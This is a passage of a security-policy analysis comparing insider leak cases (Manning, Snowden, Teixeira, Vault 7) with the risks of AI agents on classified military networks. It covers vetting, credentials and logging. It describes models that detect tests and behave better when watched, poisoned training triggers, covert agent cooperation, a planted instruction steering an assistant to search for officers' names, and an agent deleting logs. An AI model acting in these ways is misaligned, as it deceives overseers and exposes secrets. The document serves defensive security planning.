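The Inspector General found that three people in the unit knew they had a duty to report these incidents to security officials and intentionally did not, because they feared the officials might "overreact". The Inspector General thought a proper report from any of the three could have shortened the leak by several months. Other staff thought telling a supervisor was enough, partly because the rules on where to report were inconsistent. Formal discipline was slow to arrange because Teixeira was on federal orders, so it had to go through a squadron at a base in Maryland. Supervisors could avoid this by writing an informal memorandum and keeping it to themselves. Members of the unit also said they trusted one another without checking anyone's access or need to know.

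Almost everything these colleagues noticed depended on sharing a room with Teixeira, where they saw his screen and his note and heard his questions. Staff can't observe an AI component this way, so they would have little to report under a rule that requires them to report a colleague's odd behaviour. The colleagues' reasons for staying silent may be more relevant to AI components than what they observed. Nobody would be protecting a friend by ignoring an automated alert about a component's account, but the person who receives it may still worry that security officials will overreact, perhaps by switching off a tool that the whole office uses.

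Being watched also changed how Teixeira leaked. He reportedly said he started taking documents home because he worried about being caught copying text in the secure work area. His superiors had in effect closed off one method, and he switched to a worse one that exposed the original pages with their markings.

### Vault 7 and the missing logs

In the Vault 7 case, investigators had very little to read. Joshua Schulte was a software engineer at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which writes programs for breaking into foreign computers and phones. The center's developers used their own network, DevLAN. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) found that the developers shared administrator passwords, that most of the sensitive tools were not isolated from one another, and that users could access old data indefinitely.

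Managers had already caught Schulte misusing his privileges. They ordered the transfer of administrator rights from the developers to another division, and warned him about restoring his own revoked rights. According to the Justice Department, he had secretly opened an administrator session on one of the servers before the transfer and left it open. On 20 April 2016, after the other developers had left the office, he used it to restore his privileges, break into the backups and copy the center's entire archive of tools. He then returned the network to its earlier state.

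Removing a permission from an account may not end a session already running under it, and a token issued by an identity server can remain valid until it expires. An administrator who withdraws an AI component's access therefore has to end its open sessions as well. This applies whether a person or a program opened the session, because it depends on how computers handle logins.

In the public parts of its report, the task force did not describe how the data left DevLAN, but it found that the network had no effective controls on removable media. The folder holding the finished versions of the tools seems to have been protected partly by its size. It was several terabytes, which made it harder to export, and it was also better guarded than the rest. The task force believed with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder.

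The CIA did not learn of the theft for almost eleven months, until WikiLeaks announced on 7 March 2017 that it had the tools. DevLAN had no activity monitoring (recording what each account does and checking for signs of misuse), and its servers kept no robust audit records. As a result, the task force could say only that the thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, or between 11.6 million and 2.2 billion pages. An agency that doesn't know which secrets it has lost cannot tell which operations to stop or which companies to warn. At Schulte's sentencing in 2024, the judge said that the full extent of the damage would probably never be known (Fortune, 2024).

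The three other cases show how the missing records would have helped. Investigators could list the dates and times when Manning's computers had opened a single report. The National Security Agency could identify which files Snowden had touched, even if it could not prove which he had taken. The CIA had to make what the task force called "educated assumptions".

DevLAN held the required certification and accreditation, and the task force accepted that it had complied with all of the agency's rules at the time. Those rules did not require activity monitoring on "mission systems", the specialised networks that individual parts of the CIA ran for themselves, although the agency's main office network had it. The developers had prioritised building tools over securing them, and no single officer was responsible for the security of every system. Approval to operate an AI component likewise shows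 only that the component met the requirements, and if nobody has required a record of what it reads, there may be none.

The task force also found that the CIA's offices for security, counterintelligence, medical services and personnel had not always shared what they knew, so nobody had put the warning signs together. Members of Teixeira's squadron also failed to pass on what they knew, but they wanted to protect a colleague, while the CIA's failure came from the separation between departments.

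### Fast copying and slow reading

An AI component would copy files at about the same speed as a human leaker, though security planners often treat speed as a difference between the two. Manning used a program that fetched a cable every few seconds while she did something else, and Schulte used one to copy an entire archive in a single session after work. An AI component running the same program over the same connection would be no faster.

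People can copy documents much faster than they can read them. At one minute per cable and eight hours a day, Manning would have needed 523 days to read what she copied in 13. The House committee thought that even Snowden probably did not know everything in his files. Both took material in bulk and left most of the reading to the recipients.

Bulk copying is detectable, at least in principle. An alert that distinguished a user who downloads 19,300 cables in a day from one who opens forty would probably have caught Manning. It would not have caught Teixeira, who read first and took only what he wanted. An AI component can combine the two approaches by reading the whole collection, which may be part of its ordinary work, and passing on only the fifty most damaging cables. An organisation that drew only on Manning's case might set alerts for large transfers and miss a small one that did more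 harm.

SIPRNet, JWICS and the NSA's classified networks do not connect to the public internet in a way that would let somebody email a secret to a journalist. Manning and Teixeira physically carried material out, which an AI component cannot do. Isolation may therefore protect against a component better than it ever did against people, so long as the component cannot reach a connected system and nobody carries out something it wrote. A secret hidden in an ordinary briefing could still leave in an analyst's bag, but this would take an unwitting helper at every step. The protection disappears once an organisation links the component to outside tools.

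### Leaks that nobody caught

All four of these cases became known after somebody published the material, so they are a poor sample of insiders in general. A person who wants to embarrass a government or impress friends online has to show the secrets to others, which exposes the leak, while a spy working for a foreign state can keep it hidden. The CIA's task force wrote that if the thief had given the agency's tools to a hostile government instead of WikiLeaks, the agency might still not have known. It added that the same was true of the vast majority of the data on its mission systems.

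Investigations of past leaks can't show how often insiders leak or which safeguards have worked. A safeguard that stopped somebody on the first day would have left no scandal to investigate. The failures these reports describe, such as unread logs and unmonitored printers, may also have been just as common in offices where nobody leaked anything. We can't calculate a detection rate for people from these cases, so claims that AI components are harder or easier to catch than people lack a firm human figure for comparison.

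Hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. The News Tribune reported Shaver's testimony that somebody had used one of Manning's computers to search more than 100 times for "WikiLeaks" and "Julian Assange", terms he thought seemed "out of place" on a machine for analysing intelligence about Iraq. But the record of all her searches ran to hundreds of pages, and an examiner who already knew where the cables had gone knew which lines to look for. The Army's counterintelligence staff had written a report about WikiLeaks, so an analyst could have had a good reason to search for the name. Burning discs also looks damning now, but her unit backed up its work that way.

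The same problem affects the four incidents in Teixeira's unit. The Inspector General's staff collected them after the arrest, when every witness knew what they meant. To judge how strong a warning they were, one would also need to know how many other technicians in the unit, which encouraged them to take an interest in intelligence, read it out of curiosity and never leaked it. The report's executive summary does not give that number. If there were dozens, a supervisor who reported each of them would have been wrong nearly every time. That would make the fear that security officials might overreact look a little less foolish, but it would not excuse ignoring a man who had twice disobeyed an order to stop.

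Claims about what would have prevented a leak are even weaker. The CIA's task force wrote that monitoring could have deterred, detected and possibly prevented the April 2016 theft, and the Inspector General wrote that a report from one of three people might have shortened Teixeira's leak. Both are reasonable guesses, but neither can be tested. Investigators also tend to find the kind of fault they were told to look for. The Secretary of the Air Force had asked the Inspector General to examine compliance with security rules and the unit's environment, so the report describes broken rules and lax commanders. An engineer with the same evidence might have started with the maintenance login that gave access to the intelligence files.

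## What personnel records say about screening and motive

Before Snowden and Teixeira could open a classified file, investigators looked into their lives and officials judged them trustworthy. Nobody can do quite the same for an AI component. The lack of a background check looks like a large security gap, though how large depends on what these checks look for and how well they have worked on people.

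### The thirteen guidelines

US officials judge every candidate for a security clearance against thirteen guidelines. The guidelines date from a 1995 executive order, and according to ClearanceJobs' *New Security Clearance Requirements Issued* (2017), the government kept all thirteen when it revised their details in 2017. The revised text is *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), from the Security Executive Agent, the office that sets clearance rules for the whole government. Each guideline lists things that may disqualify a candidate, followed by conditions that may excuse them. An official then weighs everything known about the person, good and bad, which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021) calls the "whole-person concept", and must refuse the clearance if any doubt remains.

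Only some of the guidelines make sense for a model:

| Guideline | What may disqualify a person | Counterpart in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Allegiance to the United States | Supporting sabotage, espionage or terrorism | Partial: sabotage during a test |
| Foreign influence | Relatives, contacts or business interests that another country could exploit | Partial: outsiders who shaped its training data or can feed it instructions |
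| Foreign preference | Serving another country's interests, hiding a foreign passport | Little: a slant towards one country in its answers |
| Sexual behaviour | Criminal or compulsive behaviour, exposure to blackmail | None |
| Personal conduct | Lying to officials, a pattern of breaking rules | Clear: false statements and broken rules |
| Financial considerations | Unpaid debts, unexplained wealth | None |
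| Alcohol consumption | Drinking that impairs judgement | None |
| Drug involvement | Illegal drugs, misuse of prescription drugs | None |
| Psychological conditions | Conditions that impair judgement or reliability | Clear: erratic, deceitful or manipulative behaviour |
| Criminal conduct | Offences, with or without a charge | Partial: acts that would be crimes if a person did them |
| Handling protected information | Disclosing secrets, or reading them without a need to know | Clear: the same acts |
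| Outside activities | Work for a foreign government or another body with conflicting interests | Little: its developer may have such customers |
| Use of information technology | Breaking into systems, moving data onto unauthorised ones | Clear: the same acts |

The four guidelines with a clear counterpart all concern conduct, which testers can observe in a model. The guideline on psychological conditions is one of them because it does not require a diagnosis, and its examples include chronic lying and bizarre behaviour.

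Most of the guidelines with little or no counterpart for a model concern a person's circumstances. Investigators ask about debts, which are not themselves breaches of security, because someone who owes a lot of money has a reason to sell secrets. The debt therefore helps predict what the person might do later. Investigators can assess a model only by its conduct.

Even where a guideline can be applied to a model, the excuses it allows may not make sense for one. An official can overlook an old offence that is unlikely to recur, or a security breach that happened because the instructions were unclear. People grow up, and they usually learn from a mistake once somebody explains it. A model's weights stay the same until somebody changes them, so a model that mishandled a file because of an unclear instruction will probably do so again, as will every other copy.

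The Security Executive Agent concedes that there is "no positive test" for allegiance, only negative indicators, so officials may find evidence that a candidate is disloyal but cannot prove that one is loyal. People often object that a model that passes its tests may still be dangerous. That objection is fair, but security clearances have always had the same weakness.

### Most known spies had clearances

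The best public figures on Americans who betrayed secrets come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the Defense Department set up in 1986 after the arrest of the Navy spy John Walker. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, analysed 209 people in the center's database. Most were convicted of espionage or a related crime, and the rest include people who defected or died before trial. Herbig divided them into 68 who began before 1980, 74 who began in the 1980s and 67 who began in 1990 or later.

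Of the 209, 138 (66%) held a clearance when they started, 62 did not, and the status of nine is unknown. The share with a clearance fell from 75% in the earliest group to 55% in the latest, partly because prosecutors had begun to treat other offences, such as illegal exports, as forms of espionage. Among the 186 who committed what Herbig calls classic espionage (passing controlled national security information to a foreign government), 134 (72%) held a clearance and another ten relied on one they had held earlier. Of the 62 without a clearance, 21 had an accomplice with access to classified information.

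The database shows that officials approved at least 138 people who went on to spy or were already spying. This does not show that screening is useless. Almost everyone in a position to hand over classified documents has a clearance, so most people who do it would have one even if screening worked well. An enormous number of cleared people also never betrayed anything. To measure what screening achieves, we would need to know how many rejected candidates would have become spies, and nobody can find that out.

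There is much less evidence on leakers. The database has seven of them, including Manning but not Snowden, whom no court has tried. Only one of the seven, John Kiriakou, appears on Herbig's list of people without a clearance. He was a former CIA officer who disclosed things he remembered from his old job. Seven is too few for percentages, and they are a small share of all leakers. Between 2005 and 2009, agencies referred 153 leaks to the Justice Department, which opened 26 cases, identified 14 suspects and indicted none of them.

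### When people turned

A background check can only find what already exists when it is done. It might catch someone who already works for a foreign intelligence service, but it can do little about an honest employee who changes ten years later.

The database includes both kinds. Kendall Myers was an example of the first. Cuban intelligence recruited him and his wife in the late 1970s and told him to look for a job with access to secrets. In 1985 he became an analyst at the State Department, where he obtained a secret clearance and later a top secret one. The couple spied for Cuba for three decades. Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer with a top secret clearance, was an example of the second. He was 59 and working as a military planner in Hawaii when he met a Chinese graduate student at a conference in 2011. They became lovers, and he began to answer her research questions with classified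 information.

The ages in Herbig's data suggest that late changes are common, though Herbig does not count how many people fall into each group. Among those who began spying in 1990 or later, 51% were 40 or older when they started, compared with 24% in each of the earlier cohorts. Those who held clearances had probably held them for some time.

Many had also run into trouble shortly before. Herbig found reports of debt for 68 of the 209 (33%), marital problems for 20 and an extramarital affair for 20. An immediate financial crisis seems to have set off the espionage for 16 people, and a conflict at work or with somebody close to them for another 16. Herbig describes a common pattern in which a problem builds for months until some further event, perhaps another lawyer's bill, pushes the person into acting.

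Herbig's data include no comparison group of loyal employees, so the figures cannot show how much a debt raises the risk. The data come mostly from press reports and court papers, and much of the information is missing.

### Two checks that came out clean

Snowden's first investigation for a top secret clearance took place in 2005, when a University of Maryland research center sponsored him for a job as a security guard. According to the House Intelligence Committee, the only derogatory information it turned up was that a woman who knew him did not recommend him for access. A counsellor he had seen recommended him without reservation, and he passed a polygraph.

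Snowden's 2005 polygraph result may well have been right. The committee offers no evidence that he was planning anything then, and he began his mass downloads in July 2012, two weeks after a reprimand over an angry email exchange with a supervisor. Other insiders have prepared for the test. Ana Montes, who spied for about 17 years and became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on Cuba, went to Cuba for training in 1985, and Herbig notes that the course included practice polygraphs.

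Teixeira's check was much more recent. Officials approved him for top secret material in June 2021, about eight months before the FBI thinks he started posting it. The check had found some negative information, which the Inspector General of the Department of the Air Force does not describe. Officials decided that it did not rule him out, and they told his unit only that he had passed, because units do not routinely receive the details. The Inspector General found signs that he could have been subject to enhanced monitoring, and thought his unit might have acted sooner if it had known the details.

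In Teixeira's case, investigators did find something, but it was lost when the file was reduced to a yes or a no. An agency could easily repeat this mistake with an AI component. The office that approves the software may have a long test report describing the conditions in which the model misbehaves, while the unit that uses it sees only the approval. The agency would have less excuse for not sharing the report, since a model has no privacy to protect, although its developer may want to keep the results confidential.

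### Continuous vetting

Because people can change after they are cleared, the government is replacing periodic reinvestigation with continuous vetting, which uses automated searches of criminal, financial and other records. This is part of a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0. A new arrest or an unpaid debt produces an alert, and an official decides whether it matters.

This should catch some of the troubles in Herbig's data earlier, especially the debts. It would probably have missed Bishop's affair, which left no public record. He reported the relationship, as the rules required, but changed the woman's name to a man's. A quarrel by email or a post in a private chat group would not show up in a search of court records either.

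Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to adapt continuous vetting to AI models and to keep confirming that a model is reliable. In one respect this is easier than vetting people. An employer may not find out that an employee's marriage has failed, but a model changes mostly when an engineer changes it, and the agency can retest the model after each change it hears about.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* proposes that operators keep an inventory of everything that shapes an agent's behaviour, including the model version, the standing instructions, the initial memory and the connected tools. If the model is open, the operator can compute a digital fingerprint of the weights to check whether they have changed, but if it is closed, the operator has to rely on a certificate from the supplier.

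An agent with a long-term memory may also change without any update, because what it stored last month affects what it does today. The survey cites simulations in which behaviour shifted significantly after about 1,000 interactions, though it treats that number as a rough estimate. It also cites a study of companies' agent deployments in which fewer than 20% had any monitoring of behaviour across sessions.

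### What moved them

Money was the main motive for 102 of Herbig's 209 people (49%). Divided loyalties, meaning a commitment to another country or cause, came next (52, or 25%), followed by disgruntlement (27, or 13%) and a wish to please somebody (19, or 9%). Money was the main motive for 63% of those who began in the 1980s but for only 37% of those who began from 1990 on, when divided loyalties reached 35%.

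The summary of Herbig's study gives a lower figure for money in the latest group, 28%. This is money's share of all the motives coders recorded, and many people had several. Of the 67 people in the group, 37 (55%) had money among their motives. All of these numbers depend on coders' judgements of what people were thinking, often based on what those people said after being caught.

Blackmail is surprisingly rare. Coercion was the main motive in only five cases, all of which began before 1980, even though several of the thirteen guidelines cover vulnerability to pressure. Screening may have kept the most vulnerable people out, or foreign services may have found that paying worked better, but the data can't show which explanation is right.

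A model has no use for money, so about half of the known cases have no direct parallel. This is only limited reassurance, because spy recruiters often rely on deception as well. Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, passed secrets to Tai Shen Kuo, who paid for his gambling in Las Vegas and held out the prospect of a consulting job. Bergersen believed the information was going to Taiwan, but it went to China. Kuo needed the money to make Bergersen willing and the lie to make him comfortable, but a lie alone might be enough to get a model to leak information.

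### Testing a model before use

Behavioural testing is closer to a security clearance than an authorisation to operate is, because the authorisation does not assess how a model behaves. Testers put the model in situations where it could lie, break a rule or disclose a secret, and record what it does.

Testers can run a scenario on an AI model thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, but investigators cannot test a job candidate with thousands of different bribes. The results also apply to every copy of the model with the same weights, instructions and tools, whereas an agency that clears one analyst learns nothing about the next.

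Even a model that behaves well in all of 3,000 trials may fail often in use. A standard rule of thumb divides three by the number of trials, which gives an upper limit of one failure in 1,000 with 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that carries out 100,000 tasks a day would fail 100 times a day. The limit also assumes that the trials resemble the real work.

The survey reports a 2026 study in which leading models with access to tools kept to safety constraints in fewer than 60% of tasks. They did so much more often without tools, so a good result in a chat window is weak evidence of how a model will behave as an agent that can send email. Pistillo and colleagues therefore ask for tests in the specific setting where an agency will use the model.

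Updating a model can invalidate earlier test results. The survey cites research showing that further training on harmless material can weaken a model's safety training. This matters for military use, since Pistillo and colleagues mention a report that a model was further trained on Defense Department data. Somebody has to test the retrained version separately, whatever the developer found in the original.

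### Models that recognise a test

Testing also fails if the model behaves better because it can tell that it is in a test. Models have sometimes remarked in their written reasoning that a scenario looks artificial, which at least alerts the testers. A model that noticed and wrote nothing would be harder to catch, and its good results would look like any other model's.

The April 2026 survey goes further and claims that no test before deployment can catch a misaligned agent, which it defines as one that behaves correctly under testing.

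The claim does not follow for real agents, because a better test might still catch an agent that passed the earlier ones. A model's output depends only on its weights, its input and random sampling. If testers could give it exactly the input it would receive at work, it would behave as it does at work, apart from chance.

In practice they cannot always do so. Testers may not have realistic classified files, and the simulated replies from databases and colleagues may contain small mistakes that reveal the test. An attacker who tampered with the training data may have planted a trigger, a phrase that sets off harmful behaviour and that nobody else would think to try. According to the survey, as few as 100 poisoned training examples can be enough to plant one. These are good reasons to expect some dangerous models to pass, but they make detection difficult rather than impossible by definition.

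The survey also undercuts its own claim by recommending interpretability for planted triggers. Interpretability means examining a model's internal workings instead of its answers, and an agency can do that before deployment. It is uncertain how well this would work. In one experiment the survey describes, researchers tried to detect secret cooperation between agents from their internal activity. They detected it perfectly when it resembled the examples they had used to build the detector, but much less well when it did not.

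The other danger the survey includes is gradual drift after deployment. Earlier tests can't find drift that hasn't happened yet, just as no polygraph in 2005 could have found what Snowden decided in 2012. The survey is right that this calls for monitoring during use. Monitoring helps less with a planted trigger, since there is nothing unusual to see until the trigger fires. Once it fires, an agency that watches where its data goes might notice the leak.

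### What is missing

A model has no personal history, debts or grievances, at least none that an investigator could look up. For some purposes, this lack matters little. Myers, Montes, Snowden and Teixeira all passed background checks. Debts matter because they make people want money. A check at the start of a career could not have revealed grievances that arose years later.

Unlike test results, much of a candidate's personal history comes from people with no interest in the outcome. A bank's records and a former neighbour's memories do not depend on how well the candidate performs in an interview. But almost everything an agency knows about a model comes from its developer or from the model's behaviour under test. If the model can recognise tests, both sources may mislead in the same direction.

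Grievances and debts also take time to build up, so an employer has a chance to notice them and perhaps help. Snowden's reprimand came two weeks before his downloads began. A model that reads a planted instruction may go from ordinary work to disclosing a secret within a single task, without any earlier warning signs.

When agencies screen AI components instead of people, the hardest thing to replace may be the track record of people in general. Agencies have cleared millions of Americans since 1947, and the 138 known spies among them are a tiny fraction, even if many more escaped notice. An official who clears a stranger after a mediocre investigation is therefore usually right, mainly because most people never betray secrets. Nobody has comparable experience with AI components on classified networks, so an agency that tests a model poorly has much less other evidence for trusting it.

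## What system documents show about AI permissions and parallel access

The US military is quickly gaining experience with AI components, though most of its users so far are on an unclassified network. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI models. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reports that 1.7 million of the Defense Department's 3 million personnel had used the portal by 22 September 2026. About 500,000 of them seemed to use it nearly every day. When the second Trump administration took office, roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI.

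A day after Harper's article, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The two numbers conflict, because the portal can't have had more users in one week than it has ever had. One official was probably quoting an older count.

Personnel had also built 100,000 agents on the portal by April. According to Pistillo and colleagues, these agents may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data (Impact Level 5). Levels 6 and 7 cover classified networks, and models already run on both. In September a senior official, James Mazol, still described bringing frontier models to SIPRNet, JWICS and special access programmes as a plan. Both accounts can be true if the models already on these networks serve only particular systems, not everyone with a login.

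The Defense Department has adopted agents faster than some of its own security advice recommends. Its National Security Agency helped write the guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026. Under that guidance, organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that works with Impact Level 5 data might still be doing something routine, but that is probably not true in all 100,000 cases.

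In October 2026 the Defense Department decided to test AI for classifying information. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a memorandum from Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg that orders a small deployment within six months. The pilot will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. If it succeeds, ACME will become the single reference for the department's original classification decisions, the first rulings on how secret a piece of information is. Until now only specially designated officials, of whom there are hundreds, could make those rulings. An earlier notice to industry attributed high error rates and frequent over-classification to these officials' outdated software, and mentioned a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

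Manning, Snowden and Teixeira could open secret files, but none of them had the authority to declassify them. If ACME classifies a document too low, other systems will release it to people who should not have it, even with every access control working as designed, because those controls depend on the label. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce such errors but might also make them faster. He also warned that an adversary could infer something sensitive from many individually harmless releases. The Pentagon did not immediately tell Lawrence which models the pilot would use.

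### How a model reaches a file

A model takes in text and produces text, so it can't open a file by itself. When a user asks a question, the software around the model sends it the question with a list of available tools. The model may reply with a request to search a certain database for certain words. The software then runs the search under some account and adds the results to the model's next input. Booth and colleagues describe the same loop in their draft for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and note that it may run several times for a single request.

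The permissions therefore belong to the account, not the model. An agency can replace the model without changing which files the component can reach, but if it tightens the account's permissions, it limits the current model and any that replace it. The same is true of people, since Teixeira's maintenance login gave him access to intelligence files.

Many document assistants use a simpler design called retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches first, then gives the model the question and the passages it found. To search by meaning rather than just by keyword, it usually has to read the whole collection in advance and build an index. That takes an account with access to everything in the collection, even if each user is allowed to see only a small part of it. The index often contains a second copy of the text, which needs the same protection as the original. Booth and colleagues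 exclude this design from the scope of NIST's project, which focuses on agents that take actions.

### One query, two kinds of credentials

An invented example shows why the account matters. An analyst asks an assistant what is known about fuel supplies at a foreign port, and the relevant documents are in three file stores. She is allowed to open the first two, which contain logistics records and regional intelligence. She is not allowed to open the third, which contains reports from another command's human sources, but the assistant also serves analysts who are allowed to open it.

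| Step | Service account | Delegated credentials |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst signs in | The assistant learns who she is | An identity server also issues a token in her name |
| The model asks for a search | The software sends it with the assistant's own key | The software sends it with her token |
| The file stores check the request | All three accept it | Two accept it and the third refuses |
| The model receives the results | 40 documents, six of them from the third store | 34 documents |
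| The analyst reads the answer | It may include facts from the six source reports | It includes only facts she could have looked up |
| The file stores log the search | "The assistant read 40 documents" | "The analyst read 34 documents" |

Under the service account, the analyst may learn something from a human source without knowing that she was not supposed to. She has done nothing wrong, and the file stores have no record of her involvement. The assistant may keep its own log of who asked what, but an investigator would have to match it to the file stores' logs. That would be difficult if hundreds of people were using the assistant in the same minute, unless each request had a number that appeared in both.

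Developers can reduce the problem by having the assistant filter out results the user is not allowed to see before they reach the model. This works if the assistant has an up-to-date record of everyone's permissions. But the assistant now enforces those permissions instead of the file store, so a bug in the filter can expose all 40 documents.

Delegated credentials prevent that, but they make the log misleading. Suppose one of the 34 documents contains a planted instruction, and the model follows it and searches the regional store for the names of intelligence officers. The analyst has permission to open those files, so the store allows the search and logs it as hers. The log will show an investigator that she looked up a list of officers two minutes after asking about fuel.

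Access logs, one of the best kinds of evidence in past leak cases, are weaker when an AI assistant acts under a person's login. The logs against Manning were persuasive because a person had started each download. When staff work through an assistant, an innocent analyst may be suspected of something the assistant did, and a guilty analyst can blame the assistant. Security engineers want logs to provide "non-repudiation", which means that nobody can plausibly deny an action recorded under their name. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about identity systems for agents, points out that logs lose this property when an agent uses a person's login.

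The post recommends a third arrangement, in which each agent has its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. In the example, the assistant would present a token identifying both itself and the analyst. The third store would still deny access, and the other two would record that the assistant read 34 documents on the analyst's behalf. These records would be better than the logs from either of the other arrangements, but an investigator still could not tell from them whether the analyst asked for a particular file, the model chose it, or somebody planted the instruction. The investigator would also need a record of what the model read and wrote.

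### Agents that work for many people

The example is simple because one person asks one question. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) explains that ordinary identity systems assume human accounts that last for years, whereas an agent may exist only briefly and act for many users at once. If an agent writes one briefing for twelve people, it can safely use only documents that all twelve may open, which may be too few for a useful briefing. An agency in a hurry will probably give the agent a service account with broad access instead, which brings back the pooled permissions.

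Agents can also start other agents. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that operators can't always see these chains of delegation. If every agent passes on the user's access token unchanged, the last agent in the chain has the user's full access, even if it only needs to look up a date. NIST mentions new standards intended to reduce the authority passed on at each handover, but some of them are still in development.

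The quickest way to set up an agent that works overnight, after the user has gone home, is to give it a key that doesn't expire. Anyone who finds the key can use it, and NIST notes that developers often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Someone who stole Manning's password would have had to pass for Manning at a terminal on a guarded base, whereas a program elsewhere on the network can use a stolen key without anyone seeing it.

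NIST thinks many people rely too much on having a person approve each step. An agent on a long task may request access dozens of times, and users soon learn to click "allow" without reading. The log then contains a human approval for every action, so the agent appears to be supervised even though the user may have been approving requests out of habit.

The logs need protection from the agent. In one scenario from the Australian guidance, someone outside the IT group asks an agent that installs software updates to also tidy up the firewall logs. The agent deletes them, which it can do because its account has write access to every file on the machine. The guidance advises operators to give agents no write access to logs and to check permissions at every request, not just when the agent starts.

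Most of this advice is still provisional. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), the project's web page at NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible for it, lists the project as still soliciting comments. The centre has published a summary of the comments on its draft, but the practice guide it plans does not exist yet. Neither Harper nor Pistillo and colleagues report what kind of credentials the agents on GenAI.mil use.

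### The Army's battlefield network

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control platform (NGC2), which was built to host AI, had documented problems with its permissions. NGC2 connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The defence company Anduril built the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others under a $100 million contract. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology chief responsible for authorising the prototype, signed a memo that rated it "very high risk".

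Breaking Defense obtained the memo and first reported it in Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Reuters also saw the memo, and its fuller account appears in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025). Any authorised user could reach all applications and data, regardless of clearance or need, and the platform did not log what users did. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote. The platform also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed examining. Pomerleau also quotes Chiulli warning that these faults exposed the system to "insider threats, external attacks, and data spillage", and complaining of a rush to add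 features without oversight.

The companies disputed the memo's relevance more than its content. Anduril told Reuters that the memo was outdated and that developers had already dealt with the concerns as part of their normal work. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, which does not answer a complaint about the whole system. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped in "triaging" and mitigating the vulnerabilities.

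Some later coverage made this sound more final than it was. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) draws on Breaking Defense and cites Garciga's statement. Triaging a flaw means deciding how urgent it is, and mitigating it means making it less dangerous. Neither word means that the Army had fixed everything within a month, and the evidence that it had fixed anything came from the people responsible for the system.

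By August 2026 the platform had grown to more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Officials told Axios that every application now goes through code scans and a risk assessment before it joins the platform, and that security teams keep scanning it afterwards. In a recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Soldiers had been typing long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, so commanders also persuaded the vendors to let soldiers log in once.

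These measures address the complaint about unsafe software well, and the quarantine suggests that the Army can now see at least what applications do. They do less to address the first complaint, because an application can pass every scan and still show a soldier files he has no need to see. The officials in the Axios report do not explain whether NGC2 now limits each user to the data the job requires or records what each user opens.

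The answer matters more as AI enters the platform. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in June that Anduril, with Palantir, would supply NGC2's common data layer, which lets all the applications draw on the same information. DefenseScoop (2026) describes Anduril's Lattice software as bringing together data, applications and AI models. In GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey says the Army wants to combine data that is now stored separately and run AI on it, and that the combined data will be protected. Executive Gov reports that the Army plans to equip all 11 of its divisions with NGC2, two or three a year.

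On a platform like the 2025 prototype, where every user can reach everything, an assistant would have the same access with a user's delegated credentials as with a service account. The State Department's cable database had the same fault in 2010, when anyone on SIPRNet could open it. But the memo describes an early prototype, and reviews are meant to find such faults. Neither Reuters nor Breaking Defense reported a leak from the prototype.

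### How much faster is a model?

An AI agent would copy files no faster than Manning's script, which fetched a cable about every 4.5 seconds, but the agent could read them much faster than a person could. The following illustration uses assumed numbers and an archive of 250,000 documents, about the number of cables Manning copied.

A person who spends one minute on each of about 250,000 documents, working eight hours a day, finishes in 521 days. If a model takes five seconds per document and never stops, a single session (one run of the model) finishes in about 14 and a half days, 36 times as fast. If 100 sessions share the work, they finish in about three and a half hours.

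Most of the gain in the last case comes from the number of copies. For example, ACME is supposed to help with a backlog of 140 million paper pages. Once these were scanned, one session reading a page every five seconds would need 22 years to read them all. A thousand sessions would need eight days. One person reading a page a minute would need about 800 years.

The file store may deliver documents more slowly than the sessions can read them. To keep 100 sessions busy in the first example, it has to deliver 20 documents a second, about 90 times Manning's average rate of one every 4.5 seconds. At Manning's rate, reading the archive takes 13 days however many sessions there are. An administrator can therefore limit how fast a model reads the files by limiting how fast its account may open them.

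Reading matters to a leaker mainly because it makes selection possible. If the model marks 1% of the archive, 2,500 documents, as worth a closer look, a person can read those in a little over five days instead of spending 521 days on the whole archive. The model can help without being a good judge of secrets, because reading 2,000 dull documents takes the person only four days. Missing important documents would be worse, and a model that doesn't know an agency's current operations might well miss some.

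Speed also shortens the time available to notice a leak. Manning's computer was downloading cables for nearly two weeks, so someone checking the firewall logs for misuse each week could have caught her before she finished. A hundred parallel AI sessions that start after lunch would finish the same work by evening. A log read days later can only help establish what was lost.

### Ten thousand sessions at once

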